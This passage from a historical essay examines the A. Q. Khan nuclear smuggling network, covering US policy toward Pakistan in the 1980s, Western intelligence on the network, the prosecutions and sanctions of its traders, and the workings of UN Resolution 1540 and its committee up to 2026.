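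A delay of that length would still have mattered. According to The New World, Pakistan had planned to use plutonium when it started its bomb project in January 1972, and Khan persuaded the prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to favour centrifuges. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Proliferation Activities and the Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission* recounts that American diplomats stopped France from delivering a plutonium extraction plant in the late 1970s. Without Khan, Pakistan would have struggled with both plutonium and centrifuges. It would probably still have got its bomb some years later, because it had lost a war to India in 1971 and India had since tested a nuclear device.

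The effect on the later sales could have been greater. The European traders appear to have driven the first sale, to Iran. According to *Shopping for Bombs* (Corera, 2006), Khan was not present when that deal was made in Dubai in 1987, and he received less than a quarter of the proceeds. But the traders were selling designs and parts from Kahuta, which Khan ran with little supervision. A different director might have bought from the same men without letting them sell his drawings. Iran could then have sought leaked designs elsewhere, as Iraq did at MAN Technologie.

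Arresting Khan a little later might have done more good. He visited the Netherlands several times after September 1976, by which time the BVD had Veerman's detailed report. Detaining him on one of those visits would have deprived Pakistan of its project leader while it was building the plant, and prosecutors would have had more evidence by then.

### Washington after the invasion of Afghanistan

American officials understood the Pakistani programme much better by the start of 1979. That January, the senior diplomats Saunders and Pickering warned the secretary of state in *Pakistan's Nuclear Program Policy and Legal Implications for the United States* (1979) that Pakistan was building nuclear facilities quickly and in secret. In April President Jimmy Carter cut off aid under the Symington amendment, a 1976 law that penalised countries for acquiring enrichment technology outside international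 inspection.

Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. On the 26th, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, wrote to the president that the Afghan resistance had to continue, although the rebels were badly organised and had no sanctuary. Pakistan was the obvious sanctuary and route for weapons, so Brzezinski (1979), in *Reflections on Soviet Intervention in Afghanistan*, wanted to reassure it with guarantees and arms. The Arms Control Association's *Turning a Blind Eye Again?* quotes his statement that "our security policy toward Pakistan cannot be dictated by our nonproliferation policy".

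Carter largely agreed. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*, Brzezinski passed Carter's decisions on to the secretary of state. They included renewed arms sales, two destroyers and $40 million in food aid. The United States would restate its nuclear policy but urge Pakistan to put the problem aside "for solution later". Pakistan's President Zia understood this, telling the American ambassador in mid-January 1980 that Carter's latest statement gave the impression that the nuclear issue "need not be an obstacle", according to Dawn's *Afghan war helped Pakistan keep nuclear option* (2018).

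In 1981 the Reagan administration obtained a $3.2 billion package of economic and military aid for Pakistan, with a waiver of the Symington sanctions until September 1987. US intelligence on Pakistan's nuclear programme stayed good throughout. In July 1982 Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to tell Zia privately that Washington had "incontrovertible intelligence" about the programme, according to the Wilson Center. Two years later the ambassador in Islamabad, Dean Hinton, praised the CIA's station chief for his resourcefulness and said he would sleep better if the station found out less.

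Congress tried to limit the president's freedom with two laws in 1985. The Pressler amendment made most aid to Pakistan conditional on the president certifying each year that the country did not possess a nuclear explosive device. The Solarz amendment cut off aid to any country whose government or agents illegally tried to buy American goods for a bomb. Both left the president to judge the facts, and the Solarz amendment also let him waive the cutoff on security grounds.

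### The Pervez case

The Solarz amendment was tested in July 1987, when American officials arrested Arshed Pervez, a Pakistani who was trying to buy beryllium, a metal used in weapons, and a special steel for centrifuges. He had also tried to bribe a customs official for an export licence. Pervez was working for Multinational Inc., a front company that the State Department had already identified as a purchasing agent for Khan. Its chief executive, Brigadier Inam ul-Haq, fled the United States at the last minute. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) documents the dispute that followed, using declassified papers.

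Kenneth Adelman, who headed the US arms control agency, thought the law plainly applied. He wanted Reagan to invoke it and to offer a waiver only if Pakistan stopped its illegal purchases and accepted a verifiable halt to enrichment above 5%. He suspected State Department lawyers would try to "lawyer their way around" the amendment. The State Department wanted to avoid a hasty reaction because talks with Moscow over Afghanistan had reached a critical stage and a quarrel with Pakistan would weaken the president's negotiating position. This concern had some basis, since British and Australian diplomats in Islamabad had suggested in 1986 that Pakistan would seek an accommodation over Afghanistan if American aid ended.

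On 17 December 1987 a jury convicted Pervez on five of eight counts. On the same day Reagan informed Congress that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. In January 1988 he invoked the Solarz amendment and waived it in the same decision. He argued that cutting aid would harm American strategic interests and would be unlikely to stop the bomb anyway. (Pervez later won a retrial, pleaded no contest to the beryllium charge and left prison in April 1990.)

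Reagan's certificate may have been true in a narrow sense, if Pakistan had all the parts of a bomb but had not put them together. Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of the CIA, has since said Pakistan had the bomb by 1987. It is harder to defend the White House's statement in January that Pakistan was still honouring "crucial nonproliferation criteria". Five months earlier Michael Armacost, an under-secretary of state, had told Zia that Kahuta was enriching uranium to more than 90%, although Zia had promised Reagan to stay below 5%. Zia laughed this off and said the Americans would have to accept his word. Even the 5% limit was a modest demand, because enriching uranium to 5% takes most of the separative work needed to reach 90%.

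Officials also could not treat Pervez as a lone smuggler. At the end of December, the State Department's intelligence chief, Morton Abramowitz, wrote that the purchasing network "could not exist without the umbrella of government approval, protection, and funding".

Richard Barlow, then a CIA analyst, was involved in the arrests and has since become the best-known critic of this policy from inside the government. He told Dawn about the arrests and the waiver that followed. He left the CIA, joined the Pentagon's non-proliferation office in early 1989, and soon lost that post after complaining that officials were misleading Congress about Pakistan. The declassified papers support him on the main point, that officials knew more about Kahuta than the president admitted publicly.

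Some journalists also allege that State Department officials warned Pakistan of the arrest, helping Inam escape. The evidence for this is weaker. Armacost told Zia that his department had alerted Pakistan to an urgent problem through letters and the ambassador. But he also said the department had tried and failed to get information about the customs investigation. A general warning about smuggling would not have told Inam when to flee, though it might have made him more careful.

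Critics of the Solarz amendment had predicted the outcome. Congressman James Leach said in July 1987 that the law put an administration under so much pressure that a waiver was "virtually inevitable", and he preferred a partial cut in aid. Norman Wulf of the arms control agency later proposed a similar approach: withholding particular military deliveries, such as radar aircraft, until Pakistan reduced its enrichment. Somebody wrote "NO" beside the proposal. Pakistan might have refused, because it valued the bomb more than the aircraft, but the administration could have tried this without abandoning the Afghans.

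Hardly anyone in this debate considered that Pakistan might export its weapons technology. Senator John Glenn did, and warned publicly that it would reach the Middle East, particularly Iran. Iran had already made its first purchase when Pervez was arrested, so a harder line that summer could not have prevented that sale, but it might have driven some of the traders out of business before Iran's second deal and Libya's large order. President George H. W. Bush let the Pressler sanctions take effect in 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan. According to the Arms Control Association's article, there is little evidence that anyone shut down Khan's suppliers even then.

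### Signs of a seller in the 1990s

The end of the Afghan war removed the main reason the United States had for tolerating Pakistan's nuclear program. The United States had also lost most of its leverage, because it was no longer giving Pakistan aid that it could threaten to withdraw.

The New World reports that the CIA knew of the 1987 sale to Iran by 1989, but that its analysts thought it was a one-off or had led nowhere. Greg Treverton, who co-wrote the article, chaired the National Intelligence Council under President Obama, so the account is informed. However, it is a recollection from long afterwards, and the article gets several dates wrong. For example, it says Libya first contacted the British and Americans after the BBC China seizure, but their talks had begun half a year before that. Albright and Hinderstein put the first Western suspicions of Pakistani help to Iran a little later,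 by the early 1990s, and agree that governments did little about them.

The analysts had a point about Iran. Iran said it hardly worked on the P-1 centrifuge before 1993, so its purchase had led to almost no progress. But they misjudged the seller, who had surplus machines, willing partners and no reason to stop at one customer.

Khan did a poor job of hiding his interest in selling. From the late 1980s his staff published technical papers on centrifuges, detailed enough to show that they knew the subject. His laboratory handed out brochures at arms fairs for vacuum equipment and other goods useful in an enrichment plant. In 1999 the Pakistani government advertised its procedures for nuclear exports and listed gas centrifuges among the goods. None of this proved a secret sale, since a country with a new industry might advertise it for prestige, but it should have made people ask who was buying.

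A stronger clue came from Iraq, where IAEA inspectors discovered in the mid-1990s that Khan had offered in 1990 to help Baghdad with centrifuges. Together with the suspicions about Iran, this suggested that he had approached two countries, and the offer to Iraq also included a weapon design. The Iraqis said they had received nothing, which may have made the discovery seem less urgent than it was.

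Corera, the BBC's security correspondent, places much of the blame on European governments. Their intelligence services had known the traders for years and monitored their telephones and order books. One trader told Corera he knew somebody was watching every deal he did with Khan. But the services were used to looking for goods going to Pakistan, and they could not have told from a crate bound for Dubai whether the final buyer was in Islamabad or Tehran. They could have followed more of those crates beyond Dubai, or questioned the traders about customers other than Pakistan. Corera thinks the agencies lost track of Khan in the 1990s, just as his sales were picking up.

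### The penetration of the network

American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network by 2000, according to Albright and Hinderstein. The CIA and Britain's MI6 listened to Khan's calls, tracked his money and travel, and recruited people around him, eventually including the Tinners. Corera says that from about 2000 the agencies had a reasonably good idea that Khan was dealing with Libya.

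Western intelligence agencies had large gaps in what they saw of the network, though accounts from former officials can make their coverage sound complete. The New World quotes one CIA official as saying, "We were inside his residence, inside his facilities, inside his rooms," but people who ran a successful operation have reason to remember it that way. The Tinners apparently kept quiet about the weapon designs, and the search at Taranto missed a container. The agencies also overheard the traders talking about another customer and could not work out who it was.

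The British and Americans kept watching the network while they argued at length over how to use what they knew. They considered covert action against the workshops in Malaysia, including blowing some of them up, but ruled it out. To arrest the traders, they would have needed cooperation from many governments and would have had to convince each one that the intelligence was sound. In Pakistan, Khan was a national hero under official protection, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the United States needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda. Preparations for the war in Iraq took up much of their remaining attention.

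### The case for waiting and what it cost

The best argument for waiting is that removing Khan alone would not have stopped the trade. Musharraf removed him from his laboratory in March 2001, but the Libyan order went ahead. To end the trade, the agencies had to find the workshops, the shippers and the paymaster, and informants were most likely to know who they were. An early raid could have exposed the informants and left the remaining suppliers free to start again under other names.

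Musharraf was also hard to persuade. In New York in September 2003, CIA director George Tenet showed him details of Khan's activities, but Pakistan did not arrest Khan until after Libya's disclosures and a call from Colin Powell, the secretary of state, early in 2004. Powell recalled telling Musharraf that the Americans knew so much they would go public within weeks. They had less evidence in 2001 and would probably have won less cooperation from Musharraf then.

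Meanwhile the network kept delivering. The table leaves out whatever reached North Korea in these years, because the dates are too uncertain.

| Date | What the network supplied or copied | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2000 | Two sample L-2 centrifuges for Libya | Libya gave them up after December 2003 |
| Late 2001 or early 2002 | Weapon design papers for Libya | The papers are under IAEA seal, but other copies may exist |
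| From 2002 | Secret designs, copied onto CDs in Dubai | Unknown |
| From December 2002 | L-2 components in large quantities | Inspectors found them in unopened boxes |
| Up to August 2003 | Parts from the Malaysian factory | Officials seized some at Taranto, and Libya declared a container they had missed |

The hardware did little harm in the end, because Libya never received the rotors it needed and surrendered what it had. The agencies could not have counted on that. Corera calls Libya's decision to disclose its program a lucky break in a stalled debate, and nothing suggests that the agencies had set a date or a level of deliveries at which they would act regardless. If Libya had stayed silent, they might have waited until it had a working plant.

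The files were a worse loss, because copies of a CD may remain after it is surrendered. Waiting also gave the network time to destroy evidence. By mid-2002 Khan's associates suspected they had been discovered, and they shredded papers and deleted emails in large numbers, according to The New World. This made it harder to learn how far the network reached, which was the main purpose of waiting.

The agencies could perhaps have acted about ten months earlier by stopping one of the first big shipments of L-2 parts in December 2002. Like the seizure at Taranto, this would have required a cooperative port but not Musharraf's consent. It might have kept some designs off the CDs, but it might also have alarmed the Libyans before they opened talks. To keep the weapon papers from Libya, the agencies would have had to act by the end of 2001, when they knew much less about the network and Washington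 had just enlisted Musharraf against al-Qaeda.

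## What happened to Khan and his associates in court

Only the Netherlands ever put Khan on trial. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison for nuclear espionage, but an appeal court overturned the verdict in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons. According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), prosecutors did not renew the charges because Pakistani security made it impossible to serve a summons and they could not obtain the documents he had taken to Pakistan.

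On 24 December 1988, the authorities caught Khan in a car near the Belgian border, travelling under a false name with Henk Slebos, his old friend and supplier. Slijper recounts that the authorities deported Khan to Pakistan. Prosecutors could have solved the problem of the summons by handing him one then, but without the documents they might still have lost.

Khan cited the reversal as proof of his innocence, according to *The A. Q. Khan network*, a Norwegian defence research report (Breivik and Toft, 2007). In 1993 he told a journalist that the Dutch had written to his lawyer withdrawing the accusation.

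### The confession and the pardon

On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television, in English, to illegal nuclear dealings. He said he had started them himself, without government approval, and spoke of an "error of judgment". Musharraf gave him a conditional pardon within a day and confined him to his home in Islamabad. Pakistani investigators also questioned between 11 and 25 employees of his laboratory, KRL, and held most of them for some weeks, but prosecuted nobody.

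The official reason for the pardon was that a trial of a national hero could set off an uprising. Slijper suspects that Pakistan's leaders were more afraid of what Khan might say in court about them and people abroad. Both reasons could be true, and the second would have applied whether or not Khan had acted for the state.

The IAEA and the United States asked to interview Khan, but Pakistan refused, arguing that it could not let foreigners question a man who knew so much about its weapons programme. The concern was real, but the refusal meant that no outsider could cross-examine a witness who kept changing his story. Pakistan did let the IAEA send written questions, and officials relayed his answers, though some questions reportedly went unanswered.

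Pakistan relaxed Khan's house arrest in 2007 and again in 2008. In interviews that summer, Khan withdrew his confession and said that Musharraf had forced him to be the national "scapegoat", according to Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate*. In January 2009 Prime Minister Yousuf Raza Gilani called Khan "a closed chapter", The Himalayan Times reported. On 6 February the Islamabad High Court declared him a free man, but the government kept him under guard and continued to restrict his movements. He died in Islamabad on 10 October 2021, aged 85.

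### The intermediaries

Breivik and Toft count about fifteen people in eight countries who had faced charges by February 2007. The table covers the main intermediaries except the Tinners. None of the Tinners returned to prison under their 2012 plea agreement.

| Person and country | Alleged role | Charge | Outcome | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henk Slebos, Netherlands | Supplier to Pakistan's programme | Exports without a licence | 1986: six months, suspended, and a fine. 2005: one year, eight months of it suspended, and fines | None by September 2007, with an appeal pending |
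| Gotthard Lerch, Germany | Helped design and produce the piping for Libya's plant | Breaches of weapons-control and foreign-trade law | 2008: five and a half years and a payment of €3.5 million | 21 or 22 months before the verdict |
| Gerhard Wisser, German living in South Africa | Arranged the piping for Libya and supplied Pakistan | Breaches of non-proliferation and nuclear energy law, and forgery | 2007: 18 years, all suspended, three years' correctional supervision and confiscation | Some weeks in 2004, then house arrest |
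| Daniel Geiges, Swiss-born South African | Wisser's engineer | Breaches of the same non-proliferation and nuclear laws | 2008: 13 years, all suspended, and confiscation | Some weeks in 2004 |
| Johan Meyer, South Africa | Built the piping | Possessing and trading in nuclear equipment | 2004: prosecutors withdrew the charges and he became a state witness | Six days |
| B.S.A. Tahir, Sri Lankan living in Malaysia and Dubai | Coordinated the Libyan order | None | No trial | Detained from 2004, length uncertain |
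| Peter Griffin, Britain | Middleman for Libya's workshop, which he denies | None | Britain ended its inquiry without a prosecution | None |
| Günes Cire, Turkey | Electrical and metal parts for Libya | None | Died in 2004, before any inquiry | None |
| Selim Alguadis, Turkey | Electrical equipment for Libya | Under investigation in 2007 | No verdict by February 2007 | Unknown |

A South African judge sentenced Wisser to 18 years in prison but suspended the whole term. National Prosecuting Authority (2007) lists the sentences as ten, five and three years on three groups of charges. His lawyer told reporters that he was "very pleased because he's not going to jail", according to Oneindia (2007). Mail & Guardian's *Nuclear trial* (2008) reports that Geiges was 69 and gravely ill with cancer when he made an agreement similar to Wisser's.

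Two German traders who had supplied Pakistan fared worse. In 1998 a court sentenced Ernst Piffl to 45 months for exporting unfinished centrifuge parts. In 2005 Rainer Vollmerich was sentenced to just over seven years for falsifying papers about who would use the goods he had shipped to Pakistan through South Africa. That was the longest sentence anyone connected with the network had received by 2007. Germany had reformed its export and criminal laws in the early 1990s. Before then, according to *Pakistan's rise to nuclear power and the contribution of German companies* (Ricke, 2013), its agencies had lacked the means and legal authority to prosecute such cases.

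### The case against Lerch

Even under the reformed laws, the German case against Gotthard Lerch, a vacuum engineer who had known Khan since the 1970s, nearly failed. Swiss police arrested Lerch in 2004, and Switzerland extradited him the following June, but Germany had to drop a treason charge to secure the extradition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *German Trial Promises a Look Into the Nuclear Black Market*. That left charges under two export laws, the tougher of which, the War Weapons Control Act, allowed up to 15 years in prison for the most serious offences.

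His trial opened in Mannheim in March 2006. Prosecutors said he had earned about €28 million from the Libyan order. Much of their evidence was secret, and his lawyers complained that they could not take notes on the secret files, according to JURIST's *Nuclear secrets trial begins for German engineer* (2006).

The trial stopped in July 2006, and accounts of why differ. According to The Jerusalem Post's *German guilty of aiding Libya with nukes*, the judges said that prosecutors and investigators had documents "about which the court knew nothing". BASIC's *You rang, Dr Khan?* reports that they had also thrown out a statement by Tahir, which was the source of the €28 million figure. An American embassy cable, US State Department's *German Court to Resume Trial Against A.Q. Khan-Linked Defendant Gotthard Lerch* (2007), instead attributes the stop to a dispute over jurisdiction and unanswered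 requests for evidence from four countries. It also says that the court had suspended the trial, not ended it. These explanations are compatible, since the court could doubt that it had seen the whole file while still waiting for foreign evidence. The court released Lerch on bail and later let him go home to Switzerland.

South Africa had the best evidence, including the piping itself and Wisser, who named Lerch as a partner when he pleaded guilty. Germany had sent South Africa ten requests for legal assistance since 2005. Eight went unanswered, and South African officials answered the other two informally, saying they could not help until they had finished their own investigation. German diplomats suggested that Wisser testify by video link, but the South Africans showed no interest. Anything South Africa passed on informally would probably not have been usable in court.

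A new trial began in Stuttgart in June 2008 and ended on 16 October with a plea agreement in which Lerch admitted helping to design and produce the piping. *A.Q. Khan Associate Lerch Avoids Jail Time in Deal* (US State Department, 2008) reports that one of the prosecutors told American diplomats they had settled because foreign governments had not cooperated. She said that of 15 requests for help, only those to Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Malaysia had been of real use, and that Britain and the United States were among the countries that answered partly or not at all. Yet South African prosecutors had publicly thanked both countries for evidence or other help in the Wisser case. The two governments were evidently willing to help some prosecutions, so a general policy of secrecy does not fully explain what happened in Germany.

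The court counted Lerch's 22 months in custody towards his sentence and took off another year because the case had dragged on for almost four. He would serve the rest on probation. (The cable puts the rest at a year and a half, but its own figures leave 32 months.)

The verdict also left Lerch's place in the network unclear. The judge said he had not been a leading player. A prosecutor told the court that Lerch had not belonged to Khan's network at all, according to DW's *Nuclear Advice* (2008). This is hard to reconcile with the consulate's report that he had admitted to being Khan's long-time associate. The prosecutors had probably reduced their case to what they could prove.

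### Why the sentences were light

Some of the traders' work was legal where they did it. Malaysia did not control the parts that the SCOPE factory made, and Griffin said that for two decades he had sold Pakistan everything "that could legally be sold". Dutch law also failed to cover some brokering. In 2004 Slebos allegedly asked a Swiss agent to buy aluminium tubing in Russia and send it to KRL or a related institution through Switzerland and Dubai. The Dutch alerted the Swiss, who warned the Russian firm, and it cancelled the sale. But the Dutch could not prosecute Slebos, because the metal had never entered the Netherlands. The Dutch had once required a licence for such deals but had apparently narrowed the rule to military goods during the 1990s.

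Even where there was a law, prosecutors had to show what the goods were for or what the seller knew. Slebos got a year in prison in 1985 for trying to export an American oscilloscope without a licence. The appeal judges reduced this to a suspended sentence, partly because nobody had proved that Pakistan would use the instrument in its nuclear programme. In 2001 a British court gave Abu Siddiqui a suspended sentence for exports to Khan, because the judge believed he had not known that Khan ran Pakistan's nuclear programme. The judge may have been right, but this was a generous view, since Siddiqui was a director of the European branch of Tahir's company and his father had published a memoir the year before about travelling around Africa with Khan.

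Secrecy was also a problem in South Africa, where prosecutors wanted to try Wisser and Geiges behind closed doors, arguing that an open trial could teach others how to make nuclear equipment. The *Mail & Guardian* and a free-speech group successfully opposed this in court. Both defendants then made plea agreements that left out classified material, avoiding a trial that might have lasted three years. The prosecutors denied any connection between the agreements and the ruling.

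The Mail & Guardian suspected that the prosecutors were protecting an ally. Its article *Nuclear traffic web stays secret* (2008) reported that Wisser's agreement mentioned equipment for an unnamed "country other than Pakistan", which reliable sources had identified as Iran. Libya is more likely, because the prosecutors had named it in their own statement five months earlier, although it is odd that they then refused to name the country.

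Prosecutors often had to make agreements with defendants to get any evidence at all. Meyer avoided a possible 15 years in prison by testifying, and Wisser and Geiges promised to tell the authorities what they knew. These agreements were reasonable if they led to bigger convictions, but South Africa did not make Wisser available for the foreign trial where his testimony would have mattered most.

Delay helped the defendants too. Cire died before anyone could investigate him. The Dutch indictment of Slebos in 2004 covered only exports between 1999 and 2002, though he had been supplying Khan since the 1970s. Statutes of limitation probably prevented prosecution for most of the older deals.

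National protection mattered most for Khan and Tahir, the two men at the centre. Pakistan kept Khan from foreign investigators, and Malaysia did the same with Tahir, calling his case a national matter because he had a Malaysian wife and permanent residence. Malaysia published the account Tahir gave to police, which named most of the other suspects, but no defence lawyer could test it. Griffin, for example, says Tahir framed him with forged documents, according to Export Law Blog. A German prosecutor named Griffin in court as a key member of the network, but Britain never charged him. He later won damages from a London newspaper that had wrongly reported that he was convicted in Malaysia.

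### The American sanctions of January 2009

The United States could impose sanctions without a conviction. On 12 January 2009, after a review lasting several years, the State Department (2009) announced sanctions against 13 people and three companies. They included Khan, Tahir, Lerch, Wisser, Geiges, Alguadis, Peter Griffin, his son Paul, and Meyer's firm, Tradefin. The people on the list could no longer benefit from loans or guarantees by the Export-Import Bank, which supports American exports (Federal Register, 2009). The government also blocked any property that ten of them had under American jurisdiction and barred Americans from dealing in it.

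Howard Berman, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the sanctions "belated". Libya had given up its programme five years earlier, and several of the men had already been through the courts. The sanctions could still hurt a trader who needed American goods or had assets in the United States, but they would have had little effect on a retired engineer with neither.

The Tinners were not on the list, perhaps because they had worked for the CIA. Slebos was also missing, although he had supplied Pakistan for longer than almost anyone. In December 2019 the government lifted the sanctions against Tahir at his request, according to Visual Compliance's *Consideration of Buhary Seyed Abu (BSA) Tahir's Request to Terminate Sanctions* (2019).

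### Prison and lost business

Slijper thinks the law failed. He calls Slebos's 2005 sentence "risible" and argues that it showed other traders how little they had to fear. The fines support his view, since Slebos and his companies had to pay €197,500, slightly less than his Swiss front company OPAK made in profit in 1981 alone.

Exposure and lost business arguably hurt the traders more than the courts did. In the 1980s Dutch officials warned suppliers not to deal with Slebos. Unlike a prosecution, a warning required no proof of what the goods were for. Philips's cryogenics department stopped selling to him, a steel supplier received the same warning, and a Rotterdam firm cancelled an order for lathe parts. His lawyer complained that this amounted to a ban on practising his profession.

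But Slebos found other suppliers. One investigator estimated that from the early 1990s he sent Pakistan about one shipment a week. Officials used the catch-all clause against his exports about 15 times between 1996 and 2004. At that rate, they can have stopped only a few per cent of his shipments, though many of the others may have been harmless. Publicity did not deter Khan much either. Piffl accidentally revealed at his 1998 trial that he had been cooperating with German intelligence, but Khan kept sending orders to Piffl's firm until 2001.

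The trade with Libya stopped because Libya gave up its programme, Pakistan confined Khan and Malaysia detained Tahir. Prison sentences cannot have ended it, because nearly all the trials of Libya's suppliers came afterwards. Longer sentences might still have discouraged such suppliers earlier. Slebos admitted that he carried on in the 1980s knowing he risked a fine, and the courts eventually gave him only a fine and a suspended sentence.

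Confiscation may have been a better punishment than prison or publicity. Wisser gave up €2.8 million and 6 million rand. Lerch gave up €3.5 million, which the court estimated was everything he had earned from the deal, but if the prosecutors' original figure was right, he kept seven-eighths of the money.

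## Resolution 1540 and the Proliferation Security Initiative

Prosecutors could charge Khan's partners only where a law covered what they had done, and some of the countries where they operated had no such law. The NPT binds only the governments that join it, and Pakistan had never joined. Libya violated the treaty by ordering a secret enrichment plant, but the treaty did not apply to Tahir or to the Malaysian factory that made his parts.

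Governments responded with two measures. In May 2003, the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), an arrangement among willing countries to stop suspicious cargoes in transit. On 28 April 2004, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every country to outlaw the trade itself. The vote came twelve weeks after Khan's televised confession. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, negotiations had begun in late 2003, so the confession may have added urgency but was not the source of the idea.

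### What Resolution 1540 requires

The first three paragraphs of the UN Security Council's *2004 United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) set out the main duties. Paragraph 1 bars states from giving any form of support to non-state actors who try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the missiles that deliver them. Paragraph 2 requires states to pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors from doing any of these things, attempting them, or helping or financing anyone who does.

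These paragraphs fit a terrorist group better than the Khan network. A centrifuge is not a weapon, and the network's customers were governments. If a national law copied paragraph 2 word for word, a trader who sold centrifuge casings to Libya might not have broken it.

Paragraph 3 of the resolution addresses the network's activities more directly. It requires each state to account for and protect "related materials", police its borders against trafficking and brokering, and control exports, re-exports, transit and transshipment. States must also control the financing and transport involved in such trade, check who the end users are, and set penalties for violations.

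The Council defined related materials as materials, equipment and technology that could help make the weapons and that appear in multilateral agreements or on national control lists. Drawings can therefore count as well as hardware. But the definition excludes items that appear in neither, and Pakistan's buyers had relied on such items since 1976. A catch-all clause like the Dutch one of 1996 would cover them, but the Council did not ask for one. It also required controls to be "appropriate" and "effective" without defining either word.

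Most of the later paragraphs only "call upon" states to act. The main exception is paragraph 4, which set up a committee of all Council members, initially for two years, to report on how states were carrying out the resolution.

Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or organisation "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Khan ran a state laboratory, but he would still count as a non-state actor if he sold centrifuges without permission. If his government approved a sale, he was acting for the state, and paragraphs 1 and 2 would not apply to him. The case is harder if a general took a bribe to approve the sale, because the general's consent might have given Khan some authority, but hardly *lawful* authority.

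### Could the Council make law for everyone?

States normally take on duties of this kind by joining treaties. The Security Council instead used Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind all members once it has found a threat to international peace. Chatham House, the London policy institute, explains that the Council followed its 1992 declaration in treating the spread of these weapons as such a threat.

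Many governments were uneasy that Resolution 1540 used Chapter VII to set general rules with no end date, because the Council had mostly used Chapter VII to deal with a particular country or crisis. According to the Acronym Institute, states and observers asked whether the Council was turning itself into a legislature, whether the resolution would legitimise weapons in the hands of only some states, and why it left out multilateral disarmament. The last two questions were awkward because the five members with a veto all had nuclear weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a guide by a disarmament group, says the text was "not easily adopted". The Council held an open debate on 22 April, six days before adopting the resolution unanimously.

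The final text addresses some of these concerns. Its preamble mentions disarmament obligations, and paragraph 5 protects existing rights and duties under the NPT and the chemical and biological weapons treaties. Each state passes the required laws through its own procedures. The Acronym Institute thinks the changes met many of the concerns but left some distrust, perhaps more about how the Council had acted than about the result.

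Another argument for using a resolution is that a treaty would have taken years and nobody could have made Pakistan sign it. This is a good argument for binding every country at once, but it is weaker on speed, because each country still had to write its own law. Malaysia, for example, passed its Strategic Trade Act only in 2010. Still, no treaty has replaced the resolution. In *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, a British statement to the Security Council, Jennifer MacNaughtan calls it the only universal, binding instrument for keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, including criminal networks.

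### What the committee counts

The 1540 Committee keeps a table for each country, called a matrix, of the measures that country has taken. For the 2016 review there were 332 possible measures for each of the 193 UN members, or 64,076 in all. Its *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016) counts 30,632 of them as taken, about 48%. The share was 85% in the group of Western European and other states and 28% in Africa.

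After 2011, the average number of recorded measures per country rose from 134 to 159, or by nearly a fifth. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2016) describes the change as a global increase of seven per cent, but it was about seven percentage points.

The totals cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and they include many duties that had little to do with Khan. The table lists nuclear-related controls that would have mattered to his network.

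| Control | States in 2011 | States in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Export control law | 116 | 137 |
| Export licensing | 90 | 114 |
| Nuclear-related materials on a national control list | 79 | 94 |
| Nuclear-related technology under export control | 69 | 73 |
| Brokering | 74 | 65 |
| Financing of illicit trade | 33 | 109 |
| End-user controls | 71 | 77 |
| Catch-all controls | 59 | 60 |

By 2016 most countries had basic export laws, but only about a third had rules on brokers, and at most 41 controlled transport services. Tahir earned his living from both brokering and transport. The number of countries with brokering rules fell by nine, but probably not because nine countries repealed their laws. The committee attributes a similar fall, for materials related to biological weapons, to a stricter reading of the laws. The large increase in financing controls also overstates progress, because most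 of these controls come from laws on money laundering and terrorist finance, which a bank could follow without finding anything wrong with a payment for steel pipes.

In 2016 the 1540 Committee found that 146 states prohibited non-state actors from making nuclear weapons and that 117 had corresponding enforcement measures. All these figures describe legislation, and even the "enforcement" entries seem mostly to record that a law carries penalties, not that anyone has investigated a case or won a conviction.

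Some of the growth also comes from better searching. The committee's experts relied increasingly on open official sources, and some of the measures they added came from laws passed before 2010 that earlier matrices had missed. The matrix does not account for what a country manufactures or how much trade passes through it, although the committee thought doing so might be useful. A missing transshipment law counts as one gap in any country, but it was a far bigger problem in Dubai than in a country with no port or industry.

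Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, wanted interested states to agree on what "appropriate" and "effective" controls involve. Writing in 1540 Compass (2016), a journal about the resolution, he said that this agreement had to go well beyond the matrix's broad yes-or-no questions. He also wanted someone to check the quality of the controls in practice, and suggested that countries review one another's systems, as Croatia and Poland had done. Rajiv Nayan, an Indian analyst in the same issue, credited the resolution with getting many sceptical countries to introduce or improve export controls. But he thought most countries had wasted the accompanying training, because the trained officials moved to posts where they did not use it.

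### The committee in 2025 and 2026

In November 2022 the Council extended the committee's mandate for ten years. By October 2025, 185 states had sent at least one report and eight had sent none, according to a statement by the chair of the 1540 Committee (2025). Thirty-nine states had sent voluntary action plans. The committee had also approved its first technical guide to export controls, 21 years after the Council made such controls compulsory, but states do not have to follow the guide.

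The United Nations' *9973rd Meeting (AM)* records that in August 2025 the 1540 Committee was still trying to agree on a programme for the period up to January 2026, and that Council members were calling for an end to the deadlock. By mid-March 2026 the committee had no chair and only six of its nine experts, according to What's In Blue's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). Russia wants the committee to direct the experts strictly, while the United States wants looser oversight and has complained that one member's opposition kept the experts away from regional meetings. Comprehensive reviews took place in 2009, 2016 and 2022, and the next is due by December 2027.

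Progress in Southeast Asia, where the network had its casings made, is still uneven. *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, reports that six of ASEAN's eleven members have passed export control laws. It also describes a forum in Manila in March 2026 where officials repeatedly said that licensing procedures and control lists alone could no longer show whether a country's controls work.

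### How the Proliferation Security Initiative works

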